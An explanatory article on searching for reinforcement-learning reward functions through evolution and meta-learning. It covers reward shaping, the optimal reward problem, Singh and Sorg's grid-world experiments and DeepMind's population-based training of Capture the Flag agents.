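# Searching for reward functions with evolution and meta-learning

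## Rewards, learning agents and the search for a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Designers usually write the reward, and the program looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing a good reward is hard, because a reward can be so rare that the program learns nothing, or so easy to collect in unintended ways that the program learns the wrong behaviour. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore sometimes used a second, slower process to search for rewards. This process trains a learner on each of many candidate rewards and keeps the rewards whose learners perform best.

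### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is usually called the agent. One example is a robot in a corridor, four steps from a door. At each moment the robot is in some state (here, the cell it stands on), takes an action (a step left or right), and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In this example, the reward is 1 for the step through the door and 0 for every other step, and the episode ends at the door.

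What the agent learns to maximize is the return, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counted for less. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the usual formula:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight to the door earns its reward of 1 on the fourth step, for a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. A robot that steps back once along the way needs six steps and gets $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. The best policy has the highest average return, so discounting favours the quicker route even though the reward itself does not depend on speed.

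### When the reward is too rare

A reward like this one, 1 on success and 0 otherwise, is sparse. It works in a short corridor because a robot moving at random soon goes through the door, and the learning algorithm can then make the steps that led there more likely. Learning becomes harder when random movement rarely leads to success. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on DoorKey, a grid-world task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the sparse reward alone, the success rate was 99.8% on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% on an 8×8 grid with the same number of training episodes.

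The mechanism is easiest to see in language-model training, where a common method samples a group of attempts at one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model being trained this way to fix real software bugs. In nearly every group, all the attempts scored zero. No attempt in such a group beats the average, so the gradient (the direction in which to change the model's weights) is also zero and the model doesn't change. The engineers had made the training run stable by then, but it still taught the model no new bug-fixing ability.

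The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra and more frequent reward for progress. The idea comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, uses a dog that has to fetch slippers: the trainer first rewards it for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. On the 8×8 DoorKey task, hand-written bonuses of this sort took success from 2.3% to 100%. Researchers also use bonuses that have no particular task in view, such as one for seeing something new. That is an example of an intrinsic reward, the part of the agent's reward that the task does not supply. Wang and colleagues tried a novelty bonus at three strengths on the same grid, and it never got the agent past 1%. (The internal reward is the whole signal that the agent trains on, task reward and extras together.)

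Denser rewards do not always help an agent learn. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a language model on a graph-search task that it initially never solved. Methods with denser rewards did not help, but the model began to learn when easier problems were added to the training set, with no change to the learning algorithm.

### When the extra reward misleads

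The corridor robot's reward could also include a bonus of 0.5 for every step toward the door, with no penalty for stepping away. One step short of the door, the robot can walk through, collect 1.5 and end the episode. It can also step back and forward forever, collecting 0.5 on every second move, for a discounted return of about 2.37 with $\gamma = 0.9$. So the best policy is to pace in front of the door. With a bonus of 0.2, walking through the door is better again, at 1.2 against 0.95. The two bonuses differ only in size, and in a task larger than a corridor the right size is hard to work out by hand.

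This has happened to real systems. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first attempts, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Almost thirty years later, Wang and colleagues saw much the same thing on DoorKey. A language model had written a reward with a bonus of 0.02 for each forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

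Bonuses can hurt performance even when the agent doesn't exploit them. On another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, finding a goal somewhere in four rooms, the success rate was 27.2% with the sparse reward and 17.7% with the hand-written shaping. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) also reports that a denser reward can lower the success rate. One compromise is to use the extra reward at first and remove it partway through training. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) describes a system that learns to build short quantum circuits this way. It trains first on a reward based on its distance from the solution, then on the plain success reward, because the distance reward alone could have left it with greedy, shortsighted solutions.

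### Which extra rewards are safe

There is an exact answer to the question of which bonuses leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, start from a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. The numbers can be anything. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

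$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task reward. Any policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the reverse. The reason takes two lines. Over an episode of $T$ steps the extra rewards cancel in pairs, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term on the right approaches zero as the episode continues, and the second depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

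For the corridor, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps left to the door. The first step forward then adds 1.3 to the reward, and a step back from there subtracts 0.6. The direct walk has a return of 4.729 and the walk with one step back has 4.590. Both are 4 higher than without shaping, so the gap between them is still about 0.14. Endless pacing has a return of exactly 4, which is less than either walk to the door. When episodes end, as they do here, the potential of every final state has to be zero, or else the leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ depends on when and where the agent stopped. The corridor meets this condition because the door is zero steps from itself.

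Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, tested the result with deliberately bad potentials on a three-state problem. With one whose values were 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward, the best policy's return fell from 0.90 to −5.05, but it was still the best policy. A bad potential can still waste time by sending the agent to explore the wrong places. A perfect potential would be the optimal value function, which gives the best return available from each state, but writing it down would require having already solved the task.

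Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number may make a worse policy come out best, unless one knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee concerns a fixed potential. Later work extended it to potentials that change during training.

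Most rewards found by search are not potential-based. Hounwanou and colleagues say this of Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward as a short program, and Wang and colleagues say it of their own generated rewards. But in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that reads images supplies the potential, and Bai and colleagues mention an earlier system that evolved the weights of a potential-based reward. A potential-based reward can change how fast an agent learns but never which policy is best, so it suits only searches that start with the right task reward. Someone who lacks a good task reward, or wants the search to find a different one, has to give up this guarantee and judge a reward by training agents on it and looking at what they do.

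### The two loops

A search for rewards does this systematically, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns a policy from a given reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop changes the reward. Comparing rewards requires a measure that does not depend on any of them, called the fitness, such as the number of matches won or the share of attempts that succeed. Choosing the fitness is a separate problem, which also has a formal version. In an evolutionary search, the outer loop keeps a population of candidate rewards and improves it by mutation and selection. One round for the corridor robot might go as follows.

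1. The population holds eight candidate rewards. Each consists of two numbers, the reward for going through the door and the bonus for a step toward it. In the first round the numbers are random.
2. The inner loop trains eight new robots, each on a different candidate and on nothing else.
3. The outer loop measures fitness. Each trained robot gets 100 attempts, and its candidate's fitness is the number of times it reaches the door within 20 steps. The robot with the oversized step bonus paces up and down, collects plenty of its own reward, and scores 0.
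4. Selection keeps the four fittest candidates and discards the rest.
5. Mutation copies each survivor and changes the copy's numbers slightly at random. Some methods also use crossover, which mixes the numbers of two survivors.
6. The four survivors and their four altered copies form the next population, and the round begins again.

At no point does anyone tell the search why pacing is bad. Rewards that cause it simply leave no copies.

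Every candidate requires a full training run. Eight candidates over fifty rounds come to 400 runs if each round trains its robots afresh. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) looks for a way to do without the outer loop because the double loop takes so much computation. The comparison in step 4 also depends on how reliable the fitness scores are, since an agent can do well by luck. How much this matters varies by task. On the 8×8 DoorKey grid, Wang and colleagues estimated that success had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards written by the same language model, and 0.3 points from chance in training. Choosing among rewards can therefore make a large difference on that task, and the scores are a reliable guide. On the robot-control tasks they examined, training luck and unexplained variation mattered more than the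 choice of reward.

The outer loop can be evolutionary, but it can also follow a gradient or use a language model to propose the next candidate. The evolutionary version came early and was modeled on nature. Abrantes and colleagues describe evolution as working across generations to set what an animal finds rewarding, while learning works within one lifetime to set how the animal acts in response.

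### Ackley and Littman's artificial world

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this division of labour between evolution and learning. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in, and each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number for how good its situation was. An agent inherited this network and kept it unchanged for life. The action network chose the agent's moves. It also started from inherited weights, but learning adjusted them, making a move more likely if the evaluation rose after it and less likely if it fell. The simulation had no explicit fitness function; agents that found food and stayed alive could reproduce, and their evaluation networks spread with them.

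The learning signal, a difference between two successive evaluations, looks much like potential-based shaping. But there was no separate task reward whose optimal policies the shaping theorem could preserve, so an evaluation network that rated carnivores highly would have taught the agent to approach them.

The original publication gave no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rates, so it is hard to tell how well combining evolution and learning worked. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075.5 steps on average before the last agent died. Those with learning alone lasted 1,014.6 steps, and those with evolution alone lasted 836.9, less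 than the 863.8 for agents that moved at random. Adding evolution to learning therefore increased average survival time by only about 6%, but the short runs put evolution at a disadvantage because they left time for few generations. Ackley and Littman had reported on worlds that ran for more than three million steps.

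## Choosing the fitness measure

Most searches since Ackley and Littman's have computed an explicit fitness for each trained agent. With such a number, the aim of the search has an exact statement. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, call it the reward design problem and write it as

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(A(R)).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the search may choose from, such as all pairs of numbers for the corridor robot, and $R$ is one candidate. $A$ is the learning algorithm, which trains an agent on a reward and returns a policy. It covers everything about the training, including the kind of agent, its settings, its environment and how long it trains. $F$ now stands for the fitness, not a shaping reward, and gives the policy a score. The arg max is the reward whose policy scores highest. Since $R$ appears only inside $A$, two rewards that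 produce the same policy have the same fitness. In *Eureka* (2023), where a language model writes the candidates, $F$ gives each one a single score and the search keeps the best.

Training involves chance, so a fuller definition needs an average. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward as the one with the highest average fitness over a distribution of environments:

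$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(R), E \rangle} \left[ F(h) \right]$$

The environment $E$ comes from the distribution $P$, and $h$ is the history of everything the agent observes and does in $E$ while it learns. This version is called the optimal reward problem and is the subject of Sorg's (2011) dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*.

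The best reward therefore depends on more than the task. A different learner, a longer training run or a new set of environments changes $A$ or $P$, which can change $R^*$. Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ includes the fitness-based reward, which gives the agent its fitness as it accumulates (one point per meal, if fitness is the number of meals). Then $R^*$ does at least as well as the fitness-based reward, because $R^*$ is the best reward in $\mathcal{R}$. But a search that estimates fitness from a few runs may not find $R^*$, and may pick a reward that does worse than the fitness-based one.

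Both formulas take $F$ as given, and nothing else in them represents what the designer wants. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car with a reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing. The designer may not think of driving on the shoulder until the car does it. If $F$ doesn't penalize it either, the search may select a reward that causes it.

### A robot that plans too short

Training on the fitness itself can fail, even though it is the obvious choice of reward, as a small example shows. A robot stands at the end of a corridor with food three steps away. At each step it can move left, move right or stay put. Before each step it compares every two-step plan, multiplying the second step's reward by 0.9, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest total. If no plan earns any reward, it stays put. Its fitness is 1 if it reaches the food within ten steps and 0 otherwise.

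With the fitness-based reward, which is 1 for reaching the food and 0 otherwise, every two-step plan is worth 0, so the robot never moves and its fitness is 0. If the robot also gets 0.1 for stepping onto a landmark one step along the corridor, going there at once is worth 0.1 and waiting a step first is worth 0.09, so it goes. The food is then two steps away. Walking to it is worth 0.9, while stepping off the landmark and back on is worth 0.09, so the robot walks to the food and its fitness is 1.

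The designer doesn't care about the landmark, and a reward of 2 for it would make the robot pace, as the oversized step bonus did in the earlier corridor. A robot that plans three steps ahead doesn't need the landmark. The food alone is worth 0.81 from its starting place, so the robot walks to the food and has a fitness of 1 with the fitness-based reward.

### Searching for rewards in two small worlds

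Singh and colleagues looked for cases like this by trying thousands of rewards on simulated animals. Their agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. In the first experiment, the hungry-thirsty domain, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid that walls divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these locations are fixed during each life but differ between lives. Fitness goes up by one for each step the agent is not hungry, and a meal relieves hunger for one step. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at every step.

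Each of the 3,240 candidate rewards gave one value to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many of them beat every fitness-based reward, meaning every reward that depended only on hunger. The best one gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the last two values matter most. The difference between them, 0.04, is in effect a penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the fitness-based ones penalized thirst this way, and fitness peaked narrowly at a penalty of 0.04. Under some rewards the agent was thirsty far less often than under the best one, but it then spent too little time eating.

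The small negative values probably also helped by encouraging exploration. The table's values start near zero, so if every ordinary step gives a slightly negative reward, untried actions have higher values than tried ones, and the agent explores. Rewards that were positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise could not have this effect, and even the best of them did very poorly.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes the second experiment, which used boxes, more fully. Two boxes stand in random corners of the same grid. A closed box always holds food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats on the step after opening the box. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. The team tried 54,000 rewards, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location.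 They tested each reward with the learning and exploration rates that suited it best, so that none lost because of poor settings.

In one version, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, when nothing the agent did could raise its fitness. The best reward for this second version gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when a box was half open, which made opening an empty box worthwhile. By the time food appeared, the agent had learned where the boxes were and how to use them, and it ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. It also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, while the agent with the best reward ran between the two and ate from both.

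Psychologists would call eating extrinsically motivated and playing with empty boxes intrinsically motivated. Singh and colleagues conclude that the difference is one of degree, since both are rewarded because they raise fitness, eating more directly than playing. The experiments show that a search can produce such rewards, but not how often it would. The researchers chose what the rewards could depend on and set the closing probability so that running between boxes would raise fitness.

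### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

A simple fitness-based reward would be enough for the agents in the boxes world if they could learn for long enough and their learner were certain to reach the best policy, but their lives are too short. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalize this argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. An agent with no limits would get the highest possible fitness from the fitness-based reward, so no other reward could improve on it. Real agents are limited in how far they plan, what they observe and how well they model the world. A different reward can partly make up for these limits, and which reward helps depends on the limit.

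They tested the argument in five experiments, the first of which resembles the corridor example. A bird lives on a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm, which can be up to eight steps away, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. A positive weight on this bonus makes the bird keep exploring.

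The researchers searched for the best two weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, optimizing the weights didn't help because the bird moves at random whatever its reward. It didn't help at depth 8 or more either, because the bird could already plan all the way to the worm. At depths in between, the best reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

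The gain was much larger when the bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. The bird's model of the world relied on the false assumption that the current observation was enough to predict the next one, and it kept predicting food where the bird had eaten before. In Singh and colleagues' results for a life of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate 1.09 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward, which had a weight of 0.989 on the exploration bonus and 0.147 on eating, the bird ate 408.7. In a longer test of the same weights, Sorg and colleagues found that the bird ate about 65% as many worms per step as one that kept track of which corridors it had already checked.

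Potential-based shaping could not have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and under this bird's faulty model the best policy for eating is the one that gets stuck. The same objection applies to the boxes. For Q-learning and similar methods, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates, which learning gradually overwrites. A shaping bonus for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food.

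Two more experiments used worlds that broke the assumptions built into the agent's model. One had a dark room in which the agent could not tell two cells apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. The best rewards included a penalty for places where the model had predicted badly, which led the agent to take a longer route around them. In the dark-room world, this raised the worms eaten per step from 0.0138 to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. The weights found for one world also worked well in the other, and so did a rounded version of them.

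Sorg and colleagues designed these four worlds to expose particular limits. Their fifth experiment used the acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until the arm succeeds. The search found a reward of roughly the tip's height minus 0.1, which sped up learning at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

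If rewards make up for a learner's limits, they should become less useful as learners improve, and a reward found with one learner may not suit another. But *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that a reward learned with one algorithm still helped agents that used a different one.

### How training time changes the best reward

Every search has to limit training time, and Sorg measured the effect of that limit. On another 6×6 grid, the agent can eat worms where it finds them for 0.04 points each, or carry a worm uneaten to the fish and then eat a fish for 1 point. Fishing yields far more points but takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg ran separate searches for the best reward with lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

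For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that ate worms. From 26,000 steps on, it produced one that fished. Between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, when the agent had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, the best reward strongly penalized eating a fish, although the designer valued fish 25 times as much as worms. When Sorg allowed only rewards that rewarded fish more than worms, the agent fished only if its lifetime was about 40,000 steps or longer. The switch to fishing also came at longer lifetimes for agents that took more random actions, since these often ate the worm on the way.

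A search that saves computing time by training agents only briefly on each candidate reward may choose one that teaches an easy, inferior skill. Training longer on that reward won't necessarily lead to a better one.

### Final score or whole learning curve

In the two formulas at the start, Li and colleagues score the best policy the agent reaches during training, while Singh and colleagues count everything the agent eats in its life, including while it is still learning. This choice can change which reward ranks higher. Suppose two rewards are each used to train an agent for 1,000 episodes. With the first, the success rate climbs evenly to 80% over the first 200 episodes and stays there, for about 720 successes in all. With the second, the agent fails for 600 episodes, then climbs evenly to 95% over the next 200 and stays there, for about 285 successes. The second reward ranks higher if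 we score the best policy, but the first ranks higher if we count every success.

A final score suits a robot that trains in simulation and then does its job with a fixed policy. The whole curve suits an agent that has to learn on the job, because there every failure counts. It can also favour exploration. Zheng and colleagues use the lifetime return,

$$G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1},$$

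where $r$ is the task reward and $T$ covers all the steps of all the episodes in an agent's training. In one of their tasks, an object is worth anything from −1 to 1, and its value stays the same for the agent's lifetime. Trying it may spoil one episode but can improve hundreds of later ones. The lifetime return credits a reward for encouraging this, whereas the return of a single episode counts against it. Replacing the single-episode return with the lifetime return helped on three of their four tasks.

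Some searches compare agents before training has finished, as in population-based training (PBT), where many agents train at once and weak ones copy strong ones. Bai and colleagues warn that choosing by current score can discard "late bloomers". They describe a variant called FIRE PBT that uses how fast agents are improving, assuming that the faster-improving of two similar agents will end up better.

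Luck also affects the measures in different ways. A score at a single moment depends on whether training happened to be going well at the time. Taking the best score from the whole run is more vulnerable to luck and favours erratic runs, because the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how well the agent performs. A measure based on the whole learning curve averages over many episodes, but an agent that finds food early by accident can keep its head start for the rest of the run.

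### One environment or many

Sorg points out that a distribution of environments is mathematically equivalent to a single environment that starts with a random draw. But searching over a distribution can select a different reward than searching in one fixed environment. Across the box worlds, food always came from boxes, but the boxes were in different corners. The best reward favoured opening boxes and left each agent to learn where they were. If the boxes had always been in the same two corners and the reward could depend on location, a search could have found a reward for going to those corners, which would be useless if the boxes were elsewhere. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* lists distributions of environments among the cases where searching for a reward may be particularly useful, along with environments that change over time and agents with short lives.

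An average over environments can hide failures. A reward that always works in nine environments and never in the tenth has the same average as one that works 90% of the time in all ten. A designer who can't accept total failure in any environment could use the lowest score as the fitness instead, but that measure depends heavily on one environment.

Sampling environments also adds noise, because a candidate that happens to draw easy ones looks better than it is. Testing every candidate on the same environments removes much of this noise. A success rate of 60% measured on 100 attempts has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 5-point lead over another candidate may well be luck. More attempts shrink this error, but checking whether the training run itself was lucky requires further training runs. Li and colleagues, like many others, train one policy per candidate because each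 run takes hours.

### Absolute score or wins against rivals

In a competitive game, fitness can be the share of matches won, as it was for DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents. This measure stays useful for selection as candidates improve, because their rivals are also learning and get harder to beat. An absolute score, such as the success rate on a fixed task, stops being useful once every candidate is near 100%.

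Using wins as the fitness measure selects for whatever beats the current rivals. If the agents play only each other and a draw counts as half a win, the average win rate is always 50%, whether they are all improving or all getting worse. They may also cycle through the same strategies, as players of rock, paper, scissors would if each new strategy only had to beat the last. Matches against a fixed set of opponents can reveal whether the agents are improving, getting worse or cycling.

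The optimal reward problem becomes unstable in this setting because, as Abrantes and colleagues point out, the other agents' policies are part of each agent's environment. When the others learn, the fitness of the same behaviour changes, and so does the best reward, which may never converge. Noise is also a problem. A match gives only a win, a loss or a draw, and the result depends on which opponent the agent met, so it may take hundreds of matches to tell apart two agents of similar strength.

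## Capture the Flag: reward weights evolved during training

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a search of this kind on a team game, with match wins as the fitness. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that learned to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. *Science* published the work in 2019. Each team has a base with a flag. To score, a player touches the other team's flag, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be at the base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are holding and restart from their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map changes from match to match, and an agent sees only its own first-person view, at 84×84 pixels.

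An agent acts 15 times a second, so a five-minute match lasts 4,500 steps, and the result comes only at the end. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for winning is worth 0.22 ten seconds before the end, about 0.0001 a minute before, and about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ at the start. Agents that trained on the result alone learned nothing.

The team therefore rewarded events during the match, such as picking up a flag, and used population-based training to find how much each event should count. They called the resulting agent For The Win (FTW).

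### The inner and outer objectives

Each of the 30 agents in the population has its own policy $\pi_p$ and its own reward table $\mathbf{w}_p$. The inner loop trains the policy to maximize the discounted sum of internal rewards:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the game event that agent $p$ registers at step $t$, and $\mathbf{w}_p$ turns it into a number. The average runs over maps, teammates and opponents. The outer loop adjusts the reward table to maximize the chance of winning:

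$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p \mid \boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{P}(\text{the team of } \pi_p^{\mathbf{w},\phi} \text{ wins})\right], \qquad \pi_p^{\mathbf{w},\phi} = \text{optimise}_{\pi_p}(J_{\text{inner}}, \mathbf{w}, \phi)$$

This is the reward design problem again, with $\mathbf{w}_p$ as the candidate reward, "optimise" as the learning algorithm and the chance of winning as the fitness. But here the outer loop also changes the agent's hyperparameters $\phi_p$, settings such as the learning rate that ordinary training does not change, and the fitness depends on the whole population of learning agents, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

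### Thirteen reward weights

The reward table has one weight for each of 13 events. Quake III Arena awards its own points for some of these events, and the team used those points as a hand-set reward for comparison.

| Event | Sign of the starting weight | Default Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | + | 6 |
| My teammate captured the flag | + | 5 |
| I tagged an opponent who had the flag | + | 2 |
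| I tagged an opponent who did not have the flag | + | 1 |
| I picked up the flag | + | 1 |
| I returned our flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate picked up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returned our flag | + | 0 |
| I was tagged while carrying the flag | − | 0 |
| I was tagged without the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents captured our flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents picked up our flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents returned their flag | − | 0 |

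The Quake points are an imperfect proxy for winning. As the table shows, an agent loses no points when the other team scores, so it earns more capture points from a 10–12 defeat than from a 3–0 win.

The starting weights of the FTW agents were random in size but not in sign:

$$\mathbf{w}^{(i)}_{\text{initial}} = \epsilon \cdot p^{(i)}, \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{LogUniform}(0.1, 10)$$

The sign $p^{(i)}$ is $+1$ or $-1$, as in the table. A log-uniform draw is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. Since $\epsilon$ has no event index, the formula taken literally uses one draw to scale all 13 of an agent's weights. Every agent would then have started with the same ratios between weights, so the same policy would have been best for all of them, and their starting weights would have differed only in how they affected learning.

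Later changes multiplied a weight by a positive factor, so they could not turn a reward into a penalty or remove it. The designers had thus decided in advance which events were good or bad, and the search could change only how much each one mattered.

### Population-based training

The corridor search trained new robots in every round, but population-based training (PBT) continues training the networks it already has. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a general way to tune hyperparameters while networks train. All members of the population train at once with different settings. Every so often, a weak member copies a strong member's network and settings, changes the settings slightly, and continues training. The search takes no longer than one training run, but it needs enough hardware to do many runs in parallel.

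Because training continues from the copied network, the final policy depends on every setting along its line of descent. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $h_t$ for the settings in force at step $t$, which for the FTW agents include the reward table,

$$\theta_T = \text{step}(\text{step}(\dots \text{step}(\theta_0 \mid h_1) \dots \mid h_{T-1}) \mid h_T).$$

PBT thus scores an agent that has trained on a sequence of rewards, whereas the searches described earlier score each reward using an agent trained only on that reward.

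Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a toy problem. Two learners try to maximize $1.2 - x^2 - y^2$ from the starting point $(0.9, 0.9)$, but one learner's training signal depends only on $x$ and the other's depends only on $y$. Trained separately, each brings its own coordinate to zero and ends with a score of about 0.4. In the PBT version, the weaker learner copies the other's position every four steps and slightly changes the direction of its updates. The pair then reaches the maximum of 1.2, mostly because of the copying.

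Neither starting signal was a good proxy for the true score, but together they produced the best solution. Similarly, PBT can produce an excellent agent without finding a reward that would train another agent equally well.

PBT is also greedy, because it copies whichever agents are ahead at the moment. In the 2017 experiments, populations of 10 or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results, while populations of 20 to 40 gave consistent gains. In one of those experiments, on four Atari games, PBT already tuned a reward weight (the strength of an intrinsic reward) along with two other settings, and the average score rose from 147% to 181% of human performance.

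### The outer loop in Capture the Flag

For the FTW agents, the procedure was as follows.

1. The system picks one of the 30 agents at random, fills the other three places with agents of similar strength, and splits the four into two teams at random.
2. The agents play a five-minute match. Each one learns from its own view of the match and its own reward table.
3. The result updates the agents' Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess.
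4. At intervals, the system compares an agent with another that it picks at random. It uses their ratings to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second.
5. If the first agent is weak enough by comparison, it copies the other's network, reward table and hyperparameters.
6. Each copied reward weight then has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. Most hyperparameters change in the same way.
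7. The agent then has a burn-in period of 1,000 games, during which it learns but its settings cannot change again.

Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, which the technology news site Synced (2019) equates to roughly four years of human play. With the burn-in, each agent could therefore go through at most about 450 rounds of copying and mutation.

The choice of players in step 1 uses a bell curve centred on an even match. The likelihood of choosing an agent $\pi$ to play with $\pi_p$ is proportional to

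$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\mathbb{P}(\pi_p \text{ beats } \pi) - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

An equally strong agent is about 90 times as likely to join the match as one that $\pi_p$ would be certain to beat. Matches between equally strong agents are more informative because their results are hard to predict. With only 30 agents in the population, evenly matched agents may still have quite different styles of play.

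For the comparison in step 4, the team treats a side's strength as the sum of its players' ratings. If $\psi_i$ and $\psi_j$ are the ratings of two agents, two copies of $i$ beat two copies of $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2(\psi_i - \psi_j)/400}}.$$

Ratings let the system combine evidence from many matches, but one number per agent isn't enough to predict who beats whom when strategies form a cycle.

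### When an agent copies another

The preprint's rule for step 5 is hard to take literally. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, if an agent's estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%", the losing agent copied the better one. But two equal agents, each with a 50% chance, would both qualify to copy the other. An agent with a 60% chance would also qualify, although it is the better of the two.

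IEEE Spectrum, reporting on the *Science* publication, describes a more sensible rule: an agent copies another if its own chance of winning is less than 70% of the other's. Without draws, that means a win probability below about 41%, or a rating gap of about 31 points. Another possible reading of the preprint is that the stronger agent had to win at least 70% of the time, so the weaker agent would copy at a win probability of 30% or below, a gap of about 74 points. The difference affects how quickly one line of agents takes over the population, and it is unclear from the two accounts which rule the team used.

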